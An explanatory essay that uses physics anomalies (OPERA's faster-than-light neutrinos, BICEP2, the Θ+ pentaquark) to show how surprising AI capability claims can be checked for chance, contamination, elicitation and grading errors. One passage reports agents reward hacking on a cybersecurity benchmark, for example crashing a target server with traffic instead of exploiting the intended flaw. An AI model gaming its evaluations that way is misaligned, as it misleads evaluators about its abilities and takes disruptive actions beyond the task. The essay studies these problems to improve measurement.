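# Verifying surprising AI capability claims with lessons from physics anomalies

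## What makes a capability claim surprising, and how a measurement can mislead

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a particular kind of task under specified conditions. Laboratories make such claims when they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers make them when they test one. Most attract little attention. But occasionally a laboratory announces that a model can do something specialists thought was years away, or something that could cause serious harm, and readers who will never have access to the model have to decide how much of the announcement to believe.

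Physicists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. They call a measured result that conflicts with established theory or past experience an anomaly, and they usually suspect their own work first. In *Six questions physicists ask when evaluating scientific claims*, an article in the particle physics magazine Symmetry, the physicist Peter Onyisi describes colleagues who constantly ask themselves how they could have got it wrong. For an AI result, the equivalent question is what else could have produced the score if the claim were false. Answering it takes some knowledge of where the score comes from.

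### How evaluators measure a capability

Evaluators test an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and applying a scoring rule to its outputs. A fixed set of tasks with its scoring rule is called a benchmark. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses fairly standard vocabulary. A task is a single test with its own criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader, which may be a program, a second AI model or a person, scores each attempt. Many current tests concern agents, which are models that act over many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so its score reflects the model and the scaffold together.

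Suppose an agent has to book a flight and finishes by writing that the flight is booked. A grader that checks only this message will pass the agent whether or not a reservation exists, so a careful evaluator has the grader check the database for the reservation. If the agent really makes the booking in 75% of its trials, an evaluator who runs three independent trials and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will expect a score of about 98%, while one who requires all three to succeed, because customers want reliability, will expect the same agent to score 42%.

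### Chance, sigma and the five-sigma convention

Any score is uncertain partly because it comes from a limited number of observations. This statistical error shrinks as the number grows. If an agent with a true success rate of 75% attempts 100 tasks once each, its score will typically land within about four percentage points of 75%. With 400 tasks, it will typically land within about two points. Physicists measure such errors in standard deviations, which they call sigmas. A score of 88% on the 100 tasks would be about three sigma above the expected 75%.

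A distance in sigma corresponds to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming nothing new is going on (the null hypothesis). The chances below follow from the p-values that *A History of Disasters* (Barlow, 2025), a talk on claimed discoveries that did not hold up, lists for results above expectation.

| Distance above expectation | Chance of a result at least this high if nothing new is there | Customary word in particle physics |
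|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 1 in 6 | |
| 2 sigma | 1 in 44 | |
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | evidence |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | discovery |

The five-sigma threshold, a probability of 1 in 3.5 million, is much stricter than the roughly two sigma at which many other sciences publish. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the argument for it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists at the time searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce about three four-sigma bumps a year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld wrote that anything smaller "constitutes only a call for a repeat of the experiment". It is also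 hard to judge by eye which bumps are significant. A computer program of the same period hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no signal, and the first person to try it picked out two of the simulations as significant and passed over the real data.

Rosenfeld's worry is now called the look-elsewhere effect. People are more likely to find something striking when they examine many places, tests or attempts. Physicists correct for this when they can count the places. Grosso and colleagues recount that the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson at 5.9 sigma for the mass where it appeared and 5.1 sigma after allowing for every mass in the search. A laboratory that runs a new model through dozens of benchmarks and announces the most striking result has also looked in dozens of places. If each of 100 independent tests has a 1% chance of a fluke, the chance of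 at least one fluke is 63%.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming there is no real effect. For a five-sigma result, it is about 1 in 3.5 million. Readers usually want the probability that the result is a fluke given the data, and it is easy to mistake the p-value for that. In *Practical statistics for particle physics*, a set of lectures for doctoral students, Barlow (2019) despairs of ever getting journalists to see the difference, and even the particle physics magazine *Symmetry* describes the five-sigma convention as the odds that a signal is due to chance.

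The gap between the two can be large, because the probability a reader wants depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Barlow illustrates this with a particle beam of 90% pions and 10% kaons. A counter should fire for pions and not for kaons, and it is right 95% of the time for each. Out of 1,000 particles, it doesn't fire for 95 of the 100 kaons, but it also doesn't fire for 45 of the 900 pions. So when the counter doesn't fire, the probability that the particle is a kaon is only 68%. Similarly, if one in ten startling announcements were true, and a check passed 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about a third of the announcements that passed would be false.

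### Errors that more data does not remove

A five-sigma threshold protects only against chance. A systematic error comes from the instrument, the method or the assumptions, and repeating the same measurement does not remove it. If a physicist calculates particle momenta using a slightly wrong value for the magnetic field strength, every momentum is wrong in the same direction, and averaging a million of them does not correct the error. Barlow would reserve the term "systematic error" for uncertainties of known size and call faulty equipment a mistake. Common usage covers both, which suits a reader who only needs to know whether a number could be wrong.

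*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out that an overlooked systematic error can create a false discovery at any level of significance. In 2011, a badly fastened cable and timing errors made neutrinos appear to travel faster than light, with a significance of six sigma. Underestimating a known systematic error is nearly as bad. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) shows that if systematic uncertainty dominates a five-sigma result and is actually twice the estimate, the result drops to 2.5 sigma, and the probability of a chance fluctuation at least that large rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 160.

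AI scores have systematic errors too. One is contamination, in which test tasks or their answers reach a model, either in training or when an agent searches the web during the test, so the score reflects recall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled medical exam questions. The largest score inflation they measured was about 4%, for a different agent on a different benchmark, so exposure on that scale may not raise a score much.

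Elicitation is the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. Too little of it makes a capable model look weak. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models and measures their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, if evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International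 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, ranks this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A benchmark artifact is a feature of a score that comes from the tasks, the metric or the grading rather than the model's ability. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program that does nothing scores 38%, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In some of those tasks, the right response is to refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged, and a program that does nothing also leaves it unchanged.

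A capable agent may find such gaps on its own. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the records, for example by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On two public benchmarks the shares were below half a percent, so the problem varies a good deal from test to test.

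These errors can understate a model's abilities as easily as overstate them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The model's developer made the repairs, and the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from the grading and how much from the scaffold. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to cite the 42% as proof that AI could not do this work. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

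### Four claims in one announcement

Suppose an AI lab reports that its new model correctly answers 80% of a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, up from 40% for last year's model. As the news spreads, others may well report that AI can now help people make a pathogen. That statement combines four claims: the score is real, the ability is real, the ability is new, and the ability is dangerous in practice.

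The score is real if repeating the test under the same conditions gives close to 80% again. Psychologists who design tests call this reliability, and they distinguish it from validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Reliability is the easier of the two to check for anyone with access to the model and the questions. But repeating the test would not expose leaked answers, since they would raise the score just as much the second time.

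Whether the ability is real depends on the benchmark's validity, and benchmarks have a weak record on this. Researchers often report results as if a score and a capability were the same thing, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. It found that benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. The benchmarks may not measure separate things, or models that are good at one may also be good at the other. Either way, a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence about reasoning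 in particular. For the virus questions, a similar score on new, unpublished questions would be better evidence that the ability is real.

An ability is new only if earlier models lacked it, and last year's score of 40% may have come from a smaller token budget or a worse scaffold. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, so comparing models at unequal budgets can show an advance where there is none. Equal budgets don't fully solve the problem, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, and a small budget for both would hide part of a real difference.

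How dangerous a model is in use depends on its users and their circumstances as well as on the model. Someone who wants to grow a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may already be able to find the written answers with a search engine. The appropriate test is a human uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats such studies as a separate kind of evaluation from automatically graded tests. It also asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, because a score with the safeguards off may overstate what the public can get from the released product. A modest exam score does not prove that a model is safe, since a novice may need help with only the few steps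 that the model handles well.

### Surprise depends on the forecast

A result is surprising only if people expected something else, so the expectation deserves checking too. In particle physics, the expectation usually comes from a well-tested theory, so physicists can adjust how much evidence they require for each claim. Grosso and colleagues note that a threshold below five sigma may be enough for a process that the accepted theory already predicts, such as the production of Higgs bosons in pairs, whereas an arbitrary new particle lacks that theoretical support. No comparable theory predicts what the next AI model will score. Forecasters mostly extend a trend line through the scores of earlier models, so any errors in those scores carry over into the forecast.

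AISI's own forecasts for cybersecurity show how quickly such a trend line can become outdated. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's next estimate was 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so a model exactly on the later trend would have surprised anyone still relying on the earlier one. Both estimates also depended on the computing budget. For models from the past year, AISI later found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

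Then two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the revised trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated exception or the start of a faster trend. A wrong forecast does not make a score less valid. But AISI could not measure how much further the two models could go, because they had solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and the longest would take a skilled person only 12 hours.

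## Faster-than-light neutrinos at OPERA, 2011 to 2012

Special relativity predicts that nothing travels faster than light, and this prediction is much firmer than any trend line through benchmark scores. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration announced a measurement that conflicted with it. The team had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travelling from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second, or ns) sooner than light would have. Ten months later, after finding a badly connected cable and a clock that ran slightly fast, the team published a corrected result that agreed with the speed of light.

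### How the team timed the neutrinos

To calculate the neutrinos' speed, the team needed the distance they traveled and their flight time. Surveyors measured the distance, about 730 km, to within 20 cm, which light covers in less than a nanosecond. Light takes about 2.44 million nanoseconds to travel the full distance, so the team had to measure the flight time to within a few parts per million.

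At CERN, an accelerator fired protons at a graphite target. The collisions produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos, and a monitor upstream of the target recorded when the protons passed. Each burst of protons lasted 10,500 ns, and the physicists could not tell which proton in a burst had led to the neutrino they detected. They therefore added up the recorded shapes of all the bursts that had led to a detection to get the expected spread of arrival times. Then they looked for the shift that best matched this spread to the actual arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos.

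The two sites also needed a common time reference. Each had a GPS receiver and a caesium atomic clock, and both receivers followed the same satellites. Switzerland's metrology institute calibrated the two systems in 2008. Germany's metrology institute checked the link between them in 2011 and measured a difference of 2.3 ns, which the team corrected for.

GPS signals do not reach a detector under a mountain, so the Gran Sasso receiver was on the surface, and an 8.3 km optical fibre carried its time signal down to OPERA's master clock. The signal took about 41,000 ns to get there, and the team had to allow for this delay and for others in the cables and electronics at both sites. The table lists the main delays, from *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011).

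| Link in the timing chain | Delay (ns) | Stated uncertainty (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: control room to the equipment that timed the protons | 10,085 | 2 |
| CERN: proton monitor to its recorder | 580 | 5 |
| Gran Sasso: fibre from the surface to the master clock | 40,996 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: master clock to the detector's electronics | 4,263 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: response of the detector itself | 59.6 | about 4 |

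An error in any of these numbers carries directly into the result. If the real fibre delay is longer than the assumed one, the master clock lags behind true time. The detector then records each neutrino's arrival as too early, so the neutrino appears to travel too fast.

Physicists collect such uncertainties in an error budget, a table that lists each known source of error, the size of its correction and the remaining uncertainty. OPERA's table had twelve entries, with a combined uncertainty of 7.4 ns. The statistical error was 6.9 ns. OPERA measured the neutrinos arriving 60.7 ns earlier than light would have, six times the total uncertainty. This implied that they traveled faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

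### An announcement that asked for the error

The team posted its paper on 22 September 2011 and presented it at CERN the next day. The team called the result an anomaly, declined to interpret it, and wrote that its potentially great impact was a reason to keep looking for unknown systematic effects. James Gillies, a CERN spokesman, said the team was inviting other physicists to check the work in detail and, ideally, to repeat the measurement elsewhere.

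According to the theoretical physicist Giovanni Amelino-Camelia, who followed the affair from Rome, a significant minority of OPERA's members did not sign the papers, and some of them were rumoured to have thought the announcement premature. He described the affair in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science* (2012), a paper for philosophers of science.

The New York Times and the Washington Post ran the story in their print editions the next day, according to Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011). The Times opened with "Roll over Einstein?" but then stressed that the claim carried a big "if".

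Most physicists expected the result to be wrong. Amelino-Camelia estimates that they gave odds of ten thousand to one against it. Their doubt came partly from experience, since very few shocking results survive further scrutiny, and partly from other measurements. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, a limit more than ten thousand times tighter than OPERA's discrepancy. Those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so both results could be right only if neutrino speed depended on energy in a rather contrived way.

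Theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow also made an indirect argument against the result. They calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos should lose energy by emitting electron-positron pairs as they travel. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for such pairs in the same beam and found none. The argument was strong but not conclusive because, as Amelino-Camelia points out, it applies only to theories in which one state of motion is physically special, as rest relative to the ether once was. Physicists still wrote more than 200 papers on the anomaly in six months. Many of them preferred a one in ten thousand chance of helping to make a major discovery to the certainty of a sound but minor result.

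### Why the rerun agreed

Outsiders worried most about the statistics. The bursts of protons were 10,500 ns long and the anomaly was only 60 ns, so a slight mismatch between the expected and actual arrival times might explain it. In October and November 2011, CERN sent protons in bunches about 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so that the team could match each neutrino to the bunch that produced it. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and two weeks of running yielded only 20 usable neutrinos. On average they were 62.1 ns early, with a statistical error of 3.7 ns.

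CERN (2011) announced that the rerun "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", and added that the anomaly still needed independent measurement. The first statement was too broad. The rerun had shown that the statistical matching was sound, but the 20 neutrinos were timed with the same master clock, which received its time through the same fibre, and the team applied the same correction of 40,996 ns. An error in that correction would have affected both runs.

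The team's other internal checks had the same weakness. Daytime and nighttime results agreed within the errors, and summer results agreed with those from spring and autumn. The results for 2009, 2010 and 2011 also agreed. These comparisons can reveal an error that varies, but not a constant one, because it affects every result equally and cancels out.

A rerun like this is a repetition, which tests for chance and for errors in whatever the experimenters have changed. In an independent replication, other people repeat the experiment with different equipment or methods to avoid the original's likely errors, although separate teams can still share a bias. OPERA's result had no independent replication in November 2011.

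### The cable and the clock

OPERA's own members found the two faults when they rechecked the equipment between December 2011 and February 2012. They had measured the delay in the fibre as 40,995.5 ns in 2006, and had carried a caesium clock between the two ends in 2007 with a comparable result. The new measurement was 41,068.6 ns, which is 73.1 ns longer, because the fibre's connector at the master clock was not fully screwed in. Less light reached the receiver, so its electrical pulse took longer to rise to the level at which the electronics registered it.

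The error budget had allowed 1 ns for this fibre, which was reasonable for the original measurement because two different methods supported it. But the team wrongly assumed that the delay had stayed the same for years. At the CERN end, they had measured the delay from the control room three times in two years.

The second fault was in the master clock, whose oscillator ran fast and gained 124 ns every second. OPERA's electronics restarted their count every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew from zero to about 74 ns over each cycle. This made the neutrinos' recorded arrival times too late, which partly cancelled the effect of the cable. Adam and colleagues had described the oscillator as highly stable, but an oscillator whose rate hardly changes can still run fast.

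The two faults worked in opposite directions, so it was not immediately clear how much of the anomaly would remain. *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (Physics Today, 2012) reported CERN's announcement of 23 February that one possible effect would increase the anomaly, the other would reduce it, and both needed further tests.

### Muons through the mountain

Finding a loose connector in the winter of 2011 does not prove that it was loose when OPERA collected the neutrino data. Physicists dated the fault using data from LVD, a detector in the same laboratory, about 160 m from OPERA, designed to detect neutrinos from collapsing stars. The surrounding rock is unusually thin in one horizontal direction, towards the city of Teramo, and about once every four days a muon (a heavier relative of the electron, produced here by cosmic rays) arrives from that direction and crosses OPERA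 and then LVD. The interval between the times recorded by the two detectors should always be about the same.

Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the times of 306 such muons from 2007 to March 2012. The interval averaged 668 ns from August 2008 to December 2011, and 595 ns before and after that period. The difference of 73 ± 9 ns matches the extra delay in the fibre. The muon data also showed that OPERA's clock gained 114 ± 14 ns per second, which agrees with the direct measurement of 124 ns per second.

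This check did not require neutrinos, clocks at CERN or knowledge of the 730 km distance. It also showed which detector had changed, because LVD's three clocks had stayed synchronized. Only nine of the muons date from 2012, after the repair, and the physicists seem to have chosen August 2008 as the boundary after looking at the data, so their quoted significance of eight sigma is probably too high. But the interval after the repair was almost the same as in 2007, which is hard to explain unless a fault had appeared and then disappeared.

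The dates also explain why the fibre measurements of 2006 and 2007 agreed with each other, and why the neutrino results agreed from year to year. The connector was still properly fastened when the team calibrated the fibre, and it was loose throughout the three years of neutrino data. The two teams had already recorded most of the muons that revealed this when OPERA announced its result. They had first compared their muons to study large showers of cosmic rays.

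### What ICARUS measured

ICARUS, the detector that had looked for electron-positron pairs, was also running during the short-pulse test of 2011 and caught seven neutrinos. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that the neutrinos arrived 0.3 ns early, with a statistical error of 4.9 ns and a systematic error of 9.0 ns. An early arrival of 60 ns would have been nearly six times the total uncertainty.

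ICARUS used the same GPS link and the same proton timing at CERN as OPERA, so it was not fully independent. If it had also found neutrinos 60 ns early, the error could still have been in one of those shared parts. But it had its own detector and its own fibre from the surface, which the team calibrated in December 2011. Because its result disagreed with OPERA's for neutrinos from the same beam, the fault was most likely in the equipment that only OPERA used.

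In May 2012, CERN provided two more weeks of short pulses. The ICARUS team now had additional, independent GPS receivers at both ends and several ways of synchronising the clocks, according to *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012). OPERA's physicists monitored the fibre delay and the clock frequency throughout the run, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012). The table compares the measurements.

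| Measurement | Neutrinos | Early arrival (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long bursts, as first announced | about 16,000 | 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) |
| OPERA, short pulses of 2011, as first announced | 20 | 62.1 ± 3.7 (statistical) |
| ICARUS, short pulses of 2011 | 7 | 0.3 ± 4.9 (statistical) ± 9.0 (systematic) |
| OPERA, long bursts, corrected | about 15,000 | 6.5 ± 7.4 (statistical) +8.3/−8.0 (systematic) |
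| OPERA, short pulses of 2011, corrected | 20 | −1.9 ± 3.7 (statistical) |
| OPERA, short pulses of 2012 | about 100 | 0.6 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 3.0 (systematic) |
| ICARUS, short pulses of 2012 | 25 | 0.10 ± 0.67 (statistical) |

The uncertainties on OPERA's main result hardly changed between the first version and the corrected one. The original error bars described the known uncertainties well enough but did not account for the faults.

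### What blind analysis and outside scrutiny missed

OPERA's physicists worked blind, fixing every step of the analysis while the result was hidden from them. To hide it, they used calibrations from 2006 that they knew to be incomplete, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive 1,048.5 ns early. Once the calibrations were complete, the team applied corrections totalling 987.8 ns, which left 60.7 ns. Blinding keeps people from adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they expect, but it doesn't protect against a wrong fibre delay, because that error doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

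Amelino-Camelia feared that physicists would draw the wrong lesson and relax the rules. Teams whose results contradicted accepted physics might hold them back and search, no longer blind to the result, for an error that would remove the contradiction, which would create a bias against discoveries. The faults at OPERA could have hidden a real effect. If neutrinos had arrived 50 ns late, the cable and clock faults together would have produced a result close to the speed of light, and probably nobody would have checked the connector. It is safer to decide on the equipment checks in advance and carry them out whatever the result.

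Physics Today's *Skepticism versus open-mindedness* (2012) was more critical, arguing that the team seemed to have published before it had checked its equipment thoroughly. The criticism is fair, because the team already knew how to measure the delay in the fibre, and one more measurement before September 2011 would have shown the extra 73 ns. But the same team found the fault and disclosed it. Amelino-Camelia considered the episode science at its best, if not its luckiest, and worried about the message that the resignation of the experiment's leader would send to young experimentalists.

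The team invited public scrutiny, but it did little to find the error. Outsiders raised concerns about the use of GPS, subtle effects of relativity on the clocks and the statistics, all of which the team could answer. Amelino-Camelia notes that the community had not suspected the actual fault. Outsiders had only the paper to work from, and it listed the fibre in a table with an uncertainty of 1 ns. Finding the fault required access to the equipment or a second detector nearby.

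### Why six sigma could not settle it

A short calculation shows why physicists could reasonably dismiss a six-sigma result before anyone had found the fault. Bayes' rule says how much a result should change the odds on a claim:

new odds = old odds × (probability of such a result if the claim is true ÷ probability of such a result if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds were a million to one against faster-than-light neutrinos before the announcement. Chance alone produces a six-sigma excess about once in a billion tries. If chance were the only alternative explanation, the result could multiply the odds by up to a billion, making them a thousand to one in favour of the claim.

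But unnoticed errors can produce striking results too. Suppose they do so in 1 of every 100 measurements this difficult. Then the probability of such a result is at least 1 in 100 even if the claim is false, however unlikely the result is by chance alone. If the claim is true, the probability is at most 1, so the result can multiply the odds in favor of the claim by at most 100. That raises them from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand, which is close to Amelino-Camelia's estimate.

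| Significance | Most the odds can grow if chance is the only alternative | Most they can grow if unnoticed errors also occur 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 times | 31 times |
| 3 sigma | 740 times | 88 times |
| 5 sigma | 3.5 million times | 100 times |
| 6 sigma | 1 billion times | 100 times |

Beyond three sigma, more data barely helps, and the limit rises only if an unnoticed error becomes less likely. Suppose that half of the 1-in-100 risk lay in OPERA's statistical matching and half in its timing equipment. The short-pulse rerun would then have removed the first half and raised the limit from 100 to 200. A separate experiment with its own 1-in-100 risk and no equipment in common would have raised it to 10,000 by finding the same early arrival. The odds would still have been 100 to 1 against the claim, and physicists would have been right to ask for a third experiment.

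Rerunning the same test software on an AI model is likewise a repetition and not a replication, because a faulty grader or leaked answers would affect every run. An outside evaluator who downloads the same questions and grading program is still using the same instrument. A closer equivalent of ICARUS would be a team that writes new tasks for the same ability, grades them with its own program and runs the model in its own scaffold. If that team still depends on something from the laboratory, such as special access to an unreleased model, it should say so, because an error there could affect both results.

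## Signals that faded or were contradicted: BICEP2, the pentaquark, the 750 GeV bump and the W mass

OPERA's physicists eventually traced their result to a loose connector and a fast clock. Other striking results have faded or been contradicted without any known fault in the equipment. In 2014, the BICEP2 telescope team correctly measured a signal from the sky but mistook its origin. From 2003, about a dozen teams reported a pentaquark that does not exist, and in 2015 two experiments recorded a statistical fluke at the same mass, about 750 GeV. A measurement of the W mass published in 2022 disagrees with theory and with later measurements, and nobody has found out why.

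### BICEP2: dust that looked like gravitational waves

BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that observed the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, from 2010 to 2012. Its team was looking for evidence of inflation, a brief period of exponential expansion that many cosmologists think took place at the very beginning of the universe. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left a twisting pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the radiation (the direction in which its waves vibrate). Variations in the density of the early universe produce almost no B-modes, except for a predictable amount that arises when gravity bends the radiation on its way to Earth. Cosmologists use r for the ratio of the strength of the gravitational waves to that of the density variations.

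In March 2014, the BICEP2 team announced B-modes well above the predictable amount, which implied an r of about 0.2. The excess was real, and the Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes at the South Pole, also detected it in the same patch of sky.

But dust in our own galaxy also produces B-modes, because the grains line up with the galactic magnetic field and give off polarised radiation. The BICEP2 team knew this and estimated that dust contributed about a quarter of the signal at most. Mortonson and Seljak (2014), in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes including dust polarization uncertainty*, traced the weakness of that estimate to the team's assumption that 5% of the dust's radiation was polarised, a figure based on a preliminary Planck satellite map shown at a conference. The map also contained the unpolarised infrared glow of distant galaxies, which made the polarised share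 look too small. Planck's later maps gave an average of 8% to 10% in faint regions of the sky. The strength of the B-mode signal depends on the square of this share, so raising it from 5% to 8.5% nearly triples the dust's contribution, from a quarter of the signal to about three quarters.

BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz, where B-modes from dust and from gravitational waves look much the same. The team had compared its map with a 100 GHz map from an earlier telescope and found modest evidence against dust, but Mortonson and Seljak calculated that this comparison hardly favoured either explanation. They also found that dust without gravitational waves fitted BICEP2's measurements better than gravitational waves at r = 0.2 without dust.

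Comparing measurements at widely separated frequencies settled the question. Dust gets much brighter as the frequency rises, while the microwave background, in the units cosmologists use for these maps, has the same strength at every frequency. Planck had measured polarisation over the whole sky at seven frequencies up to 353 GHz, though far less sensitively than BICEP2 had measured its small patch. The teams pooled their data and published the result in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015).

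Let C be the strength of the cosmic pattern and D the strength of the dust pattern at 150 GHz. At 353 GHz, the dust is about 25 times brighter, so the strengths there are C and 25D. Multiplying the 150 GHz map by itself, point by point, and averaging over the patch gives C² + D², if one ignores noise. Multiplying the 150 GHz map by the 353 GHz map and averaging in the same way gives C² + 25D². The terms that mix C and D average to about zero because the two patterns are unrelated.

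Suppose the 150 GHz map multiplied by itself gives 1 unit. If the whole signal is cosmic, the product of the two maps is also 1. If it is all dust, the product is 25, and if the two contribute equally, it is 13. In general:

cosmic part = (25 × the 150 GHz map's product with itself − the product of the two maps) ÷ 24

The real analysis fitted several frequencies and angular scales at once. Ade and colleagues detected dust at 5.1 sigma. Their best value for r was about 0.05, but a universe without gravitational waves would produce a hint at least that strong 8% of the time. They therefore gave only an upper limit of 0.12, with 95% confidence. That ruled out the value of 0.2 announced in 2014 but not a weaker signal. The teams had to assume how steeply the dust brightens with frequency, using measurements from other parts of the sky. Other plausible assumptions moved the best value to between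 0.02 and 0.07, still far below 0.2.

The Keck Array's confirmation could not rule out dust, since its telescopes observed the same dust at the same frequency. More data at 150 GHz would only have made the mistaken claim more statistically significant. Leaked test questions can cause a similar problem in an AI benchmark, because a remembered answer earns the same mark as one the model worked out.

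### The Θ+ pentaquark and its eleven confirmations

Protons and neutrons consist of three quarks each, and particles called mesons consist of a quark and an antiquark. As far as physicists could tell, a particle could also contain four quarks and an antiquark, and they called this hypothetical particle a pentaquark. In 2003, the LEPS experiment fired high-energy photons at atomic nuclei and examined the particles that came out. A histogram of the combined mass of a kaon and a neutron had a 4.6 sigma peak at about 1.54 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV). Physicists named the new particle Θ+ (theta-plus).

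Barlow counts eleven other experiments that confirmed the Θ+ pentaquark. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* counts ten positive results in all and mentions that physicists involved won national prizes. Then teams with much larger samples looked for the particle and found nothing. At least one of them was repeating the experiment behind its own positive result, with the same reaction and beam energy but many more events. By 2006, physicists had effectively abandoned the Θ+.

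Chance and unpublished failures alone cannot explain this many confirmations. A fluke of at least 2 sigma occurs about once in 44 searches, so eleven such flukes would take about 480 searches, nearly all of which would have gone unpublished. The first four experiments reported 4 to 5 sigma, and eleven flukes of at least 4 sigma would take about 350,000 searches. The teams must have been much more likely to find a false peak than their stated significances implied.

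One reason for the false Θ+ pentaquark signals was probably that physicists were free to adjust their cuts. A cut is a rule for selecting which events go into the histogram, such as a minimum energy or a range of angles. Physicists need cuts because most events are background. But if they choose the cuts while looking at the histogram, they will tend to find good reasons to keep cuts that make a bump taller and reject those that flatten it. They then calculate the bump's significance as if they had considered no other cuts. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* lists this as one possible cause of the false signals, along with poor estimates of the background, poor statistical methods and bad luck.

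Physicists also counted peaks at somewhat different masses as the same particle, the Θ+, which gave each confirming experiment several chances to agree. A team that looks for a peak at only one mass, chosen in advance, is much less likely to be fooled by chance.

An experiment at Stanford shows how much such choices can matter. In 1981, physicists there measured the electric charge on small levitated spheres of niobium, and 14 of 39 measurements gave a fraction of the electron's charge, as a free quark would. Almost all other searches for free quarks found nothing. The Stanford team could see the resulting charge while deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested having the computer add a secret random number to each charge until the team had made all these decisions. The team published no further results.

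Selective publication makes the problem worse. Barlow gives the example of the A2 meson, whose peak appeared in 1967 to be split in two, with a significance of more than six sigma. Another experiment confirmed the split in 1969, but by 1971 it had disappeared. Some of the cuts had also been very creative, and teams that did not see the split did not publish, so the journals showed agreement when the experiments as a whole disagreed. Selective publication may also have helped the Θ+ claim at first, but teams with large samples did publish their negative results, and the claim lasted only about three years.

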